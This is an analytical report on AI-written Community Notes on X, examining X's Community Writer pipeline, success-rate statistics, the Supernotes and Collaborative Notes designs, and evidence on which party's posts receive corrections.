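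De and colleagues found that 4.8% of Community Notes contributors' suggestions for improving drafts by X's own AI expressed resistance to using AI at all. If raters of every leaning marked notes down because they were labelled as AI, the text of those notes was better than their ratings indicate. If right-leaning raters reacted more negatively to the label than others, it could explain part of the AI notes' weaker advantage on the right. If some raters trust a machine to be impartial, the label may have raised ratings.

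X could measure this by hiding the label from a random half of raters and comparing the two groups' judgments of the same notes. It would need to prevent raters from recognising AI notes in other ways, such as by the account that submitted them. It would also need to break down the results by rater factor, because a label that raises ratings on one side and lowers them on the other could leave the average unchanged.

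## X's own note writer, which relies on filters and training

Li and Bakker steered general-purpose models mainly with prompts. X could also train its own AI note writer, the Community Writer, on years of notes and ratings. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown as helpful. Its notes were therefore about 1.6 times as likely as other notes to be shown as helpful.

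### From flagged post to visible note

The Community Writer takes its posts from the same four lists that X offers to other AI note writers. The smallest list averaged 428 posts a day and included only posts on which several users had requested a note. The largest averaged 24,389 because it included any post with at least one sign of doubt.

A program called the Notable Post Model then predicts which posts could earn a visible note. X trained it on earlier posts, labelled by whether any note on them had been shown as helpful. It uses the post's text, its views and replies, and facts about the author, including follower count and history with Community Notes. It doesn't assess whether the post is false. A false post that few people see will score badly, because a note on it would never collect the ten ratings it needs.

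For posts on the largest list, the numbers over four weeks in June were:

| Stage | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| On the list | 682,889 |
| Selected by the Notable Post Model | 116,649 |
| Drafted a note | 76,787 |
| Submitted a note | 8,981 |
| Note shown as helpful | 946 |

Across all four lists and the program's second attempts, about 240,000 rounds of drafting led to 40,000 submissions and 3,600 visible notes. Only about 1.5% of the rounds produced a note that the public sees, so the visible notes reflect heavy selection as well as any effect of the prompts.

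### A trained model with a short prompt

Two models write the drafts. Grok 4.20 is a general-purpose model, and CN Grok is a version of Grok that X trained further on Community Notes data. Both can search the web and X, look at images and video, and decline to write a note.

Grok 4.20 has the longer prompt, which instructs the model to consider whether the post is misleading, then whether the error is serious enough that readers would value a note, and only then to draft one. Miller and colleagues summarise its criteria as favouring notes that are "convincing, concise, objective, and well sourced". Objectivity is one of four aims, and the others can conflict with it. A note on Hale's tax cut would be more concise, and perhaps more convincing, if it left out the university study that found a smaller loss.

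CN Grok's prompt contains the post, brief guidance on what a Community Note should be like, permission to decline and an instruction to match the post's language. Miller and colleagues explain that the prompt can be short because training has already shaped how the model researches and writes. They say little about that training except that it uses "inputs about what people previously found helpful". When both models produce an acceptable note, the program submits CN Grok's. X has more data on notes than anyone else, and its preferred model relies more on training than on instructions.

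The short prompt also lists the sources that users most often suggested when they requested a note. These are links to other posts on X. People who request a note already think the post is misleading, so their links could steer CN Grok towards one side's rebuttal, much as commenters could steer Li and Bakker's writer.

Miller and colleagues don't compare the two models' notes, although their system produces suitable data. On a random 10% of posts, the program could submit Grok 4.20's note alongside CN Grok's. The notes in each pair concern the same post and appear at about the same time, which removes two of the main problems in comparing AI notes with human ones. But the models differ in training and prompt, and the pairs include only drafts that passed the same filters. To separate the effects of training from those of the prompt, X would have to give each model each prompt and have people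 judge the drafts before filtering.

### Filters that predict what raters will like

Each model can produce up to three drafts of a note, and ClaimOpinion picks the best one. Other models then accept or reject that draft.

The Helpfulness Rejector is another specially trained Grok model. It predicts whether raters will approve the note, and it becomes more lenient as requests for a note on the post increase. This makes sense if many requests indicate a misleading post. But if one party's supporters request notes more often, notes on the other party's posts will face a lower standard.

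The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with 200 of the Community Writer's recent notes: 100 that X showed as helpful and 100 that raters rejected or that the program deleted after poor ratings. It is supposed to reject a draft only if the draft repeats a specific mistake. But if Hale's opponents have voted down several accurate notes about state unemployment, the model could take the subject, or the use of state figures, to be the mistake and block the next accurate note before anyone rates it.

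The Screenshot Rejector, by contrast, compares notes with their sources. It applies to posts with images or video. If a note says that a photograph comes from an earlier event, the linked page must show exactly the same photograph. This is a much stricter test than X's check that a link loads, but it wouldn't help with a text-only post about Hale, where the danger is a misread table. The Helpfulness Rejector can look up sources and might detect that unemployment was 4.6%, not 3.6%, but it is designed to predict approval.

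If a submitted note has not been shown, the program tries again with a new version after one hour and after three hours. Another filter checks that the new version differs enough from the old one to justify asking volunteers to rate it.

The program also deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed. It checks their ratings every 60 seconds and can delete a note after only three ratings if its prediction is confident enough. X gives it separate rating counts for people with negative, neutral and positive rater factors, so it can detect one-sided support early.

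Deletion saves volunteers' time. The Community Writer proposed 41% of notes but used only 22% of ratings. Of those ratings, 29% went to notes that X eventually showed, compared with 17% for the best human writers. But deletion also gives the first few raters more influence. If three of the commentator's followers reach the Hale note first and reject it, the program might delete it before anyone else can judge it. Miller and colleagues found that the predictions improve as ratings accumulate, so the earliest predictions are the least reliable. They try to compensate by requiring more confidence when a note has only three or four ratings.

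### A quota that rewards approval

The Community Writer has to pass the same entry test as other AI writers. The test is not difficult. Of the 65 accounts that began it, 47 passed, although 15 of those never published a note. Of the 18 that did not pass, 13 did not submit the required 50 notes.

Raters have had to deal with some poor notes from the admitted accounts. R Street Institute identified two AI writers whose notes fared worse than the average person's. In November 2025, Columbia Journalism Review found a note that dated a September 2025 incident to "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", although Trump was in office again. Raters kept the note from being shown.

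The quota matters more than the entry test. A new writer may submit ten notes a day. Once it has written 20 notes, its daily limit depends mainly on its success rate (approved minus rejected notes, as a share of the total). The limit rises from 15 notes at a success rate of 5% to 50 at 10% and 200 at 15%, and reaches its maximum at 20%. It drops to five if raters have rejected at least three of the last five notes that reached a verdict, and to two if they have rejected eight of the last ten.

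X tries not to punish writers for choosing obscure posts. One version of the success rate leaves out notes with fewer than ten ratings and no verdict, and the formula uses that version if it gives the higher figure. Deleted notes still count against the writer.

The quota discourages writers from correcting contentious claims. Suppose a writer has a success rate of 15%, but its rate on political posts would be only 5%. If it devoted half its notes to politics, its overall rate would fall to 10% and its daily limit would fall from 200 notes to 50, even if all its political notes were accurate and calmly worded. An operator who wanted to write as many notes as possible would do better to avoid politics.

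X itself can reduce the effect of this limit by running several accounts. One account submitting the maximum of 500 notes a day could submit only 14,000 in four weeks, about a third of what the Community Writer submitted.

### When approval is both the target and the measure

X uses raters' approval at almost every stage of the Community Writer. It trains the model that chooses posts, the preferred writing model, ClaimOpinion and the Helpfulness Rejector on that approval. Approval also determines which notes the program deletes and how many it may submit. Miller and colleagues judge the system mainly by how many of its notes raters approve, how many people see them and how many ratings they use. They don't measure whether the notes are accurate or lean towards a party.

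Because X's model is trained on millions of earlier ratings, high approval is weaker evidence of impartiality than it was when people wrote all the notes. Human writers may also hope for good ratings, but X hasn't trained them on past ratings. A trained model's approval can rise because its notes have become fairer or because it has learned what fair notes sound like.

A made-up example shows why the approval rate can't settle which of these has happened. An untrained model writes 100 notes, of which 60 are sound and 40 have a flaw that favours one party. Raters approve half of the sound notes and a tenth of the flawed ones. Training then raises the total from 34 approved notes to 46, in one of two ways:

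| | Before training | Training improves only the tone | Training improves the substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound notes approved | 30 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 45 of 90 |
| Flawed notes approved | 4 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 1 of 10 |
| Total approved | 34 | 46 | 46 |
| Share of approved notes that are sound | 88% | 65% | 98% |

The middle column has as many flawed notes as before, but they are harder to recognise, so readers should trust an approved note less. They should trust it more in the last column, even though X's figures would look the same in both cases.

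Training on raters' reactions may well improve the notes by teaching the model to cite better sources and avoid insults. X rewards approval from people who usually disagree, so a model can't succeed by flattering one party. Raters can also follow the links, and real people judge each new note. The training is riskiest where raters rarely check, as with a plausible figure from a long table or a second estimate that the note leaves out.

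Training on approval also treats an accurate note that one side rejects as a failure. Renée DiResta describes such a case from June 2026 in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. Posts on X falsely claimed that a late update of 24,000 votes had included none for the candidate Spencer Pratt. About fifty notes tried to correct the claim, but none appeared, because raters couldn't agree. A model trained on this episode would learn not to write notes like those fifty, and the Notable Post Model could learn that such posts are not worth writing notes for.

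DiResta, who has studied election rumours for years, later built an AI note writer for the 2026 midterm elections. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) reports that several models sort posts, draft notes and check each other's work, and that a human approves every submission. Raters did not always approve the notes, even when they were accurate and neutrally worded. Evidence was also hard to find. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the writer often had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an election official had already published. Raters who distrust the news media but would accept an official source could then withhold their approval.

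### Why R Street's figures favour AI so strongly

R Street Institute compared the 31,464 notes that AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026 with all human-written notes from the same period. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. For notes on politics, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%.

In Li and Bakker's field test, by contrast, X showed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human ones. It showed 18.0% of the human notes, twice the rate that R Street found for people in general. The share of notes shown therefore depends heavily on which posts people and AI writers choose.

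Users tend to flag posts with large audiences for AI writers, whereas human writers can add notes to any post, including obscure ones and cryptocurrency spam. R Street also found that 17.6% of human notes argued that a post was not misleading, which AI writers can't do.

The choice of posts could produce a gap like R Street's even if AI and human notes were equally good. Suppose X shows 20% of notes on widely seen posts and 5% of notes on obscure ones, whoever writes them. An AI writer that works only on widely seen posts will have 20% of its notes shown. If people write a fifth of their notes on those posts and the rest on obscure ones, 8% of their notes will be shown.

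R Street also compared a small number of screened accounts with everyone else. Miller and colleagues report that only 3.5% of the people writing notes in June 2026 met X's standard for top writers, which requires a success rate of at least 4% and at least ten more approved notes than rejected ones.

The comparison on politics has the same problems, and R Street identified political notes by keywords in their text. The 15.8% figure shows that AI writers can win support across viewpoints on political subjects, but not that they would do better than people who corrected the same posts.

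R Street's complaint data are more informative about wording. Raters who marked a note as not helpful chose "argumentative or biased" as a reason 12.1 percentage points less often for AI notes than for human notes. They said no note was needed more often for AI notes (50.6%) than for human notes (42.4%). In one example, a note correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke. A neutrality instruction would not have prevented this, because the mistake was writing a note at all.

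### A success rate that leaves out divisive notes

Most notes never get a verdict, so R Street introduced a second measure, the "verdict success rate":

verdict success rate = notes shown as helpful ÷ (notes shown as helpful + notes rated not helpful)

This gives 88.8% for AI notes (5,673 ÷ 6,391) and 68.5% for human notes (35,118 ÷ 51,248). R Street treats the difference as evidence of quality, since the measure excludes notes that nobody rated.

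The measure also ignores notes that X's polarisation filter held back because only one side supported them. Suppose a writer submits 100 taunting notes about Hale's opponents. The filter holds back 95 and X shows the other five, so the writer's verdict success rate is 100%. Another writer submits 100 plain notes. X shows 40, raters reject ten, and the other 50 are still waiting for ratings. That writer's rate is only 80%, although eight times as many of its notes won support across viewpoints.

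This omission appears large, based on R Street's own figures. About 22,500 of the AI notes were still marked as needing more ratings. R Street counted 7,040 of them as short of ratings and attributed the other 15,500 or so to the filter. The notes held back by the filter were roughly half of all the AI notes and more than twice as many as reached a verdict. If they counted as failures, the AI writers' rate would fall from 88.8% to about 26%.

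The 26% figure is rough because R Street describes the filter sometimes as a response to disagreement between the two sides and sometimes as a sign that only one side had rated the note. R Street also gives no equivalent count for human notes, whose rate might fall just as far. Without that count, the gap between 88.8% and 68.5% is weak evidence about which notes appeal more to both parties.

Deletion can also distort the verdict success rate, because a program that removes unpopular notes before they are formally rated not helpful raises its rate without writing better notes. Miller and colleagues avoid this problem by counting deleted notes as low-quality outcomes in their comparisons.

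### Half the visible notes from one company

A few accounts dominated AI note writing from early on. Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* reported in November 2025 that an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle had written 1,143 notes, of which X had shown 174. X had shown 105 of the leading human writer's 443 notes. By May 2026, when eight AI accounts wrote half of all visible notes, Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator worried that fact-checking on X was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers", whose program settings would determine which topics and languages the notes covered. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, replied that the growing number of visible AI notes showed that people valued them.

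R Street also believed that small operators, often individuals, built the most productive AI writers. It used this to argue against state AI laws that such people might struggle to follow.

DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, an article written with Mantzarlis and Craig Silverman, drew on Miller and colleagues' paper and the code released with it. The article reports that six Community Writer accounts run by X wrote more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all visible notes in September 2026. Community Notes was meant to take decisions about misinformation away from the company. Raters still decide which notes appear, but X now drafts most of the notes they approve.

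Miller and colleagues emphasise that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as its competitors and follows the same rules. DiResta and colleagues point out that X has other advantages. X can run Grok and search its own posts for free, while outsiders have to pay, and X can afford to produce tens of thousands of drafts. X also forbids users of its interface to train a large general-purpose model on X's content, which probably prevents outsiders from building an equivalent of CN Grok.

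The two groups also describe the quality of the notes differently. Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer had the highest approval rate of any group after they excluded notes with too few ratings for a fair test. DiResta and co-authors counted all its notes, including deleted ones, and found that X showed about 9% of them, a rate similar to those of other leading AI writers and lower than those of some of the most prolific human writers. Both findings can be right because they divide by different totals.

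Having one dominant writer matters for partisanship even if its notes are good on average, because the slants of thousands of people partly cancel out, while a slight lean in CN Grok would not. Such a lean could recur across much of what the public sees, and it might be too small for raters to notice in any single note. Readers may also judge the notes by who wrote them. X's owner, Elon Musk, is active in political disputes, and DiResta reports that he amplified the false claims about the Los Angeles count.

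X has published the Community Writer's prompts and much of its code. An outside researcher could use the prompts to test models for bias in a way that isn't possible with anonymous volunteers, for example by giving the models paired posts about politicians of different parties.

For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers from organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network, which requires its members to be non-partisan and to disclose their sources and methods. Many already used AI to summarise documents and find earlier fact-checks, and they expected AI note writers to add speed and scale. They worried about invented sources, biased or misleading text that reads well, and models that miss the local context of a claim. Many thought AI should not publish notes without human oversight.

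X's raters provide oversight, but they vote on whether a note is helpful, and few will investigate it as a fact-checker would. One interviewee thought that community notes worked well on minor or uncontroversial matters but were "pretty bad when it's a contentious issue". Bozkurt and colleagues therefore propose that AI sort the claims and help draft notes, volunteers handle simpler posts, and professionals investigate complex or high-stakes ones.

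Fact-checkers have a stake in this proposal because community notes threaten their role and, at Meta, have already replaced them in the United States. Some readers also consider them biased, which is one reason platforms gave for turning to volunteers. A more limited role would partly avoid these problems. Fact-checkers from several organisations could review a random sample of the notes X has shown, without knowing which ones the Community Writer wrote. They would have no power over what appears on X, but their findings would provide evidence of accuracy that does not depend on raters' approval.

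## Notes rewritten from other people's notes and objections

The Community Writer uses people's past ratings to predict what they will accept. Two other designs use what people have written about the post being checked. For Supernotes, the model merges notes that contributors have already proposed, and for Collaborative Notes, it revises a draft when contributors object. Because the contributors may disagree with each other, balance does not depend only on telling the model to be neutral.

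### Supernotes and their simulated jury

De, Bakker and colleagues observed in *Supernotes* (2025) that on 91% of the posts for which someone had proposed a note, no note got enough support to appear. They suspected that many of the hidden notes contained useful facts but presented only one side. A Supernote is a single note that a language model writes from several of these notes.

Suppose unemployment under Governor Hale peaked at 8.3% in 2024 before falling to 4.6%, and three contributors respond to the post that says it has doubled. The first gives only the starting and latest figures. The second mentions the peak but has no link. The third taunts the commentator but links to the state's table. A Supernote could read, "Unemployment was 4.1% in January 2023, peaked at 8.3% in 2024 and was 4.6% in June 2026," with the link. The model could take the peak from the second contributor instead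 of having to discover it.

The program gives GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, different selections and orderings of the existing notes, and the model writes a candidate note from each. The prompt still asks for "unbiased language", bans argumentative wording and new facts, and sets the usual limit of 280 characters. It states the aim as consensus among raters with diverse opinions. The prompt also includes the tags that raters gave the existing notes, so the model can see which notes people found argumentative.

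The same model, GPT-4o-mini, then checks each candidate against principles of good fact-checking, and the program discards those that fail. Broken links caused the most rejections, at 8%. Fewer than 2% of candidates failed for being argumentative or unclear, probably because the drafting prompt already covered those faults. But models judged bias poorly in the 2025 slant study, so the low failure rate here is weak evidence that the notes are neutrally worded.

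The simulated jury uses a neural network to predict whether a real rater would call a candidate note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The network receives the post, the candidate, the rater factor and a number for how generous that rater usually is. De, Bakker and colleagues trained it on 2.1 million public ratings. The program collects predictions for a whole jury and runs them through Community Notes' scoring algorithm, so a candidate that pleases only one side should lose to one that both sides accept.

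The jury also has to preserve disagreement between people the model treats as similar. Suppose the network gives each of ten similar jurors a 60% chance of voting "helpful" and a 40% chance of voting "not helpful". The program draws each vote at random according to these probabilities, which gives about six votes to four. If it always took the more likely vote, it would record ten votes in favour. Switching to random draws reduced the average error in the predicted helpfulness scores from 0.16 to 0.09.

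On past posts, the jury picked the human note with the highest actual score 70% of the time, nearly twice as often as random guessing would have. This fell to 49% for posts with more than three notes. Choosing among many candidates from one model is probably even harder, because they resemble each other more than notes by different people do.

### Three preferences out of four

De, Bakker and colleagues tested the Supernotes with 42 American adults, using quotas to recruit equal numbers from the left and right. Each person saw 12 posts from a pool of 100. Each post came with a Supernote and the best existing note, unlabeled and in random order.

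| | Supernote | Best existing note |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen as more helpful | 75.2% | 24.8% |
| Average rating, from 0 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Participants also rated the Supernotes as less argumentative and better sourced, with the largest differences in sources and important context. When participants rated both notes helpful, they still preferred the Supernote 68.9% of the time.

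The choice of posts favoured the Supernotes. De, Bakker and colleagues included a post only if the jury had scored its Supernote above both the best existing note and X's threshold of 0.40. This is reasonable for a system that would submit only its most promising drafts, but 75.2% is therefore not the success rate for Supernotes in general. The researchers also left out posts on which a human note had already succeeded, so the study did not compare Supernotes with the notes that X shows.

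The jury's predictions were also too high. It predicted a score above 0.40 for every Supernote in the test, but the participants' ratings produced an average of 0.32. Only about five people rated each note, so the algorithm's penalty for few ratings may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that a program choosing the highest of many predictions will often choose one that is too high by chance.

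De, Bakker and colleagues had the data to report the preferences of left- and right-leaning participants separately, but did not. Overall, participants chose the Supernote 75.2% of the time. If each side made half of the choices, each must have chosen it at least 50.4% of the time, because the other side could not have exceeded 100%. Neither side in this sample can therefore have preferred the existing notes on the whole, but one may have been indifferent. With about 21 people on each side, separate results would have been imprecise.

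### What the jury added to the prompt

A follow-up experiment comes closer to separating the effect of selection from that of prompting. Twenty new participants, again split evenly between left and right, compared Supernotes with randomly chosen summaries on 40 posts. The same model wrote both with the same prompt, which asked for unbiased language. Participants preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time, with a margin of error of about four or five percentage points, so choosing the best draft improved on the prompt alone.

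Some of that improvement may have come from choosing which human notes to merge. When both texts drew on the same notes, so that only the writing differed, participants preferred the Supernote 59.1% of the time, with an error range of 50% to 68%. The jury may therefore have improved the wording little or not at all. Some of the random summaries may also have had broken links, in which case the filter explains part of the improvement.

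Together, the two experiments give a rough estimate of how well the summaries would have done without the jury's selection. Participants chose the Supernote over the best existing note by odds of about 3.0 to 1, and over a random summary by about 1.6 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.9 to 1, so a random summary would have beaten the best existing note about 65% of the time. The participants and posts differed between the experiments, and preferences may not combine this way, but most of the Supernotes' advantage seems to have come from merging notes under a good prompt. Neither experiment tested the request for unbiased language, because the prompt for every draft included it.

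Supernotes also draw on a narrower range of disagreement than the method's name suggests, because the program uses only notes that call the post misleading. A contributor who thinks the commentator is right, or that the post is a joke, can affect the result only through the simulated jury. The ban on new facts keeps the model from inventing figures, but if all three notes misreport unemployment as 3.6%, the Supernote will repeat the error. The participants judged helpfulness, and De, Bakker and colleagues did not have fact-checkers verify the notes.

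### Collaborative Notes on X

X launched Collaborative Notes on 5 February 2026. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), when a contributor requests a note, Grok now also drafts one, and other contributors rate it and suggest changes. At first, only contributors with top-writer status could start a collaborative note. Roboin's *X begins testing Collaborative Notes* (2026) adds that the feature covered only posts in English, and that anyone who proposes a change learns whether Grok adopted it and why. According to Indicator, Keith Coleman of X said at the launch that suggestions had already improved the "accuracy + neutrality" of notes.

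De, Slaughter and colleagues describe a program in which Grok reads the post, the replies, any media and any existing notes before drafting a note. Automatic checks reject drafts that look like spam, have an unusual style or are rated inaccurate by a model, and the program can make up to ten attempts. Once contributors have responded, Grok decides whether their suggestions, or new developments in the story, justify another version. The program fairly readily replaces a note that raters have rejected, but it needs a much stronger reason to replace one already shown as helpful, unless that note turns out to be wrong.

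This design can correct mistakes that a Supernote would inherit. If Grok first writes that unemployment under Hale fell to 3.6%, a contributor can reply that the figure in the state's table is 4.6%. Contributors can also object to the tone. One real suggestion began, "Neutralize the language. This is too direct." This is also a neutrality instruction, but it comes from someone who has read the particular draft.

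### Which objections changed the notes

De, Slaughter and colleagues analysed every Collaborative Note up to 5 May 2026, covering 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts and 211,850 pieces of feedback. Only about 10,600 pieces of feedback were written suggestions, an average of one per post. The rest were ratings, which show Grok that people dislike a draft but not how to change it.

Grok adopted 37.7% of the suggestions that criticised a source and 31.3% of those about wording or format. It also adopted many factual corrections and requests for context. It adopted only 1.2% of suggestions that expressed a personal opinion or moral judgment, such as "Why are you defending a pedophile?" This is reassuring, since a model that adopted every angry suggestion would write whatever the most active side wanted. However, De, Slaughter and colleagues measured these rates by having Grok compare the versions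 using X's own prompt, so the rates depend on a model's judgments.

Nearly half of all suggestions (48.8%) had no link and no checkable details. When someone writes only that a note is wrong, accepting the objection may weaken an accurate correction, but rejecting it may mean ignoring a contributor who has information Grok lacks.

On average, a note's last and best versions both scored higher than its first. De, Slaughter and colleagues used regressions to find out which objections helped. They analyzed 285 revisions that had adopted at least one suggestion and had helpfulness scores for both the old and new versions. Their estimates adjust for the earlier version's score and the number of suggestions.

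| What an adopted suggestion did | Share of all suggestions | Associated change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged a claim in the note | 40.1% | +0.085 |
| Commented on policy or whether a note was needed | 21.4% | +0.086 |
| Added or requested context | 15.7% | Positive, but could be chance |
| Criticised a source | 7.3% | Positive, but could be chance |
| Changed wording, tone or format | 4.1% | +0.081 |

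An increase of 0.08 matters when a note has to reach 0.40, and it makes sense that correcting a claim would help. The result for policy comments is harder to interpret because many of them only say "Note not needed", which no new version can satisfy. The last row includes both requests for neutral language and requests to put links on a new line, so it doesn't show how much a more neutral tone helps.

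The 285 revisions in the regressions are a small and unusual sample. They make up about 3% of all revisions, assuming each post had a single chain of versions, which would put the total at about 8,500. The regressions exclude revisions that adopted no suggestion and notes with too few ratings for a score. Several estimates are only just significant at the usual threshold, and a few more or fewer revisions could change which ones are.

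A note's score improved slightly less, by 0.034, when at least one suggestion came from a strong partisan (someone with a rater factor beyond 0.5 in either direction). Very active raters were associated with improvements 0.037 larger. The first result suggests that strong partisans steer notes towards text that fewer people accept, but De, Slaughter and colleagues did not test whether left-leaning and right-leaning suggestions had different effects. They also did not report whether Grok adopted one side's suggestions more often, which would be a more direct test of bias.

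Even the overall improvement might not be due to the objections. A note that scored badly by chance will tend to score better the next time. In the regressions, notes with lower scores improved much more, which could reflect chance or the greater room bad notes had to improve. The audience also changed, because only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. A fairer test would have Grok also revise some notes without seeing any suggestions.

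### Why few readers see them

Only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes were shown as helpful, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes from the same period. If each version of a note was counted separately in the 1.8% figure, as in X's data, at most about 3% of the posts got a visible Collaborative Note.

Lack of ratings is probably the main reason. The median Collaborative Note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones. Miller and colleagues report an effective minimum of ten ratings, which ruled out at least half of the Collaborative Notes, and the penalty for few ratings would have lowered the scores of those just above that minimum.

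Revision makes the shortage worse because each new version is a separate note that needs its own ratings. By the fifth version, only 21.7% of the original raters were still taking part. A contributor who objects to a draft may therefore improve its text but reduce its chance of being seen. Collaborative Notes that reached a verdict also took longer to do so than other notes.

The posts also differ. On 76.5% of the posts with a Collaborative Note, nobody had proposed any other kind of note. De, Slaughter and colleagues could not tell whether these posts were harder to check or had smaller audiences. Most other AI notes come from the Community Writer, which drafts notes only for posts where it predicts a note will succeed. The gap between 1.8% and 14.1% is therefore weak evidence of how the notes would compare on the same post. Collaborative Notes do add coverage, since 65.9% of the posts with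 a visible one had no other visible note.

Unpopularity may still play a part. Collaborative Notes had the lowest average helpfulness scores on every topic, and some contributors dislike AI notes on principle. Their raters were also more active, having cast an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for raters of other notes, and their rater factors clustered more clearly into two camps. A polarised group can supply the opposing objections that the design needs, but it is difficult to satisfy.

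### Predicted and real disagreement

The evidence for Supernotes is better controlled, because the same people judged both texts without knowing which was which. It supports the modest conclusion that a model that merges several people's notes can produce a text that a politically mixed group prefers. Collaborative Notes were tested under more realistic conditions, with real objections, unpaid raters and breaking news, but without a comparison group. The results are consistent with objections improving a draft, but also show that a better draft may still not be shown to readers.

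The two designs have different weaknesses. A simulated jury takes no volunteer time and represents both sides on every draft, but it was trained on old ratings and can't detect that a table has a new figure. Real contributors can supply that figure, but only if someone with the right knowledge takes part. If most of those who object to the Hale note are the commentator's followers, Grok will receive suggestions mainly from one side. The process that De, Slaughter and colleagues describe doesn't require suggestions from both sides before a revision, whereas X's scoring requires support from both before a note appears.

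Combining contributors' suggestions with predictive models could avoid some of these problems. De, Slaughter and colleagues suggest using models like the one behind Supernotes to help decide which suggestions to adopt. Contributors would provide the facts and objections, and a simulated jury would estimate whether each proposed revision would gain or lose support on either side. The researchers also propose carrying ratings over from one version to the next, so that a note could be improved without losing the ratings it already had. They would use the responses of people who rated both versions to estimate how far opinion had shifted.

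Such a system would still favor notes that people approve of, so it might adopt a false objection because it was popular. A researcher could test whether objections make notes fairer or only less firm by having the same first drafts revised in three ways: with objections from both sides, with only an instruction to be neutral, and with no guidance. New readers from each party would then rate the revised notes without knowing how they were made, and fact-checkers would record whether each note still reached the right verdict.

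## Which posts get corrected

Merging notes or revising them after objections may make each one fairer, but the notes could still fall mostly on one party. Suppose an AI note writer produces 100 notes in the argument about Governor Hale, all of them accurate, calm and well sourced. Ninety correct posts by Hale's opponents and ten correct posts by Hale's allies. Two quite different situations could lead to this result:

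| | Biased selection | Real difference |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts by opponents | 100 | 900 |
| Notes on those posts | 90 | 90 |
| Misleading posts by allies | 100 | 100 |
| Notes on those posts | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that an opponent's misleading post gets a note | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that an ally's misleading post gets a note | 10% | 10% |

If selection is biased, both sides publish misleading posts equally often, but the writer corrects the governor's allies less often. If there is a real difference, the writer treats both sides alike, and the opponents publish more misleading posts. The 100 notes could be identical in both cases, so distinguishing the cases requires a count of the misleading posts without notes. Both explanations can also be partly true.

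Conservative Twitter users were substantially more likely to be suspended around the 2020 election. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* that an unbiased policy could produce that result if conservatives shared more misinformation.

### Republicans' and Democrats' posts before AI writers

The best measurement for notes written by people comes from Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*. They examined 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024, all of which called a post misleading. They used two methods to estimate each post author's party from the accounts the author followed. Where the methods disagreed or one gave no answer, they used a language model to estimate party from the author's recent posts.

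| | Republicans' posts | Democrats' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Proposed notes that X showed as helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Number of notes shown as helpful | 13,658 | 5,911 |
| Share of all notes shown as helpful | 70% | 30% |

Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many visible notes as Democrats' posts. Using only one of the two methods for estimating party gives a ratio of 1.7, and using only the other gives 2.1. The imbalance was largest on health, where 82% of the visible notes were on Republicans' posts, and smallest on the economy, at 64%.

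Renault and colleagues found that Democrats posted more than Republicans in a random sample of 474,394 X posts containing the word "the", although the Republican share had grown considerably since Elon Musk bought the company. The number of posts therefore doesn't explain why Republicans are corrected more often, but the number of views might. A note needs about ten ratings to appear, so if Republicans' posts reached larger audiences, more of their false claims would collect enough ratings. After adjusting for follower counts, the researchers still found that proposed notes on Republicans' posts had 63% higher odds of succeeding than those on Democrats' posts.

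Another objection is that Democrats may be more active in Community Notes and look for Republicans' mistakes. A commentator at Science 2.0 argued that Republicans are merely "caught twice as often", but mistook the study for one about requests for notes. Renault and colleagues accept that contributors tend to flag the other party. But they point out that X requires a note to have support across viewpoints, which should remove many unfair notes. If Democrats had been flagging Republicans indiscriminately, the Republican share should have fallen between the proposed notes and the visible ones. Instead it rose from 60% to 70%.

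That is a good answer to the charge that the notes were unfair, but it doesn't fully deal with omission, because raters can't approve a note that nobody wrote on a Democrat's post. By the study's figures, Democrats' posts would have needed another 7,747 visible notes to match Republicans' posts. At the 6.8% success rate for notes on Democrats' posts, contributors would have had to propose about 114,000 more, on top of the roughly 87,000 they did propose. Even at the Republican rate of 10.4%, they would have had to propose about 74,000 more. Omission could explain the whole gap, but that seems unlikely given how many notes would have to be missing.

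The difference in success rates is weaker evidence, because it also depends on how people use the system. Contributors proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and X showed 13 of them. Notes on a famous politician that have little chance of being shown lower the Democrats' average, whether or not ordinary Democrats often mislead. All the data come from Biden's presidency, and the balance might differ when the other party is in power.

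Together, the results make it likely that some of the imbalance was real. They do not show that Republicans posted exactly 2.3 times as much misleading material, because no one counted the misleading posts that received no notes.

### From users' requests to AI notes

As of 2026, no one appears to have published the same comparison for AI-written notes. Li and Bakker, the R Street Institute, and Miller and colleagues all report which topics AI writers cover, but not which party's posts they correct. This gap is serious because an AI writer's choice now often decides whether a post gets a correction at all. Miller and colleagues found that no human had proposed a note on 42% of the posts that had a visible note in June 2026.

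AI writers pick from X's lists of flagged posts, so any imbalance in what users flag can carry over into the notes. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 98,685 English-language posts that had each received at least five requests for a note by May 2025, before X admitted AI writers. They could score just under half of the post authors from −1 (Democrat) to +1 (Republican), based on the politicians and other public figures each author followed.

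| Requested posts | Average party score of the authors |
|---|---|
| All | −0.035 |
| With a note | +0.023 |
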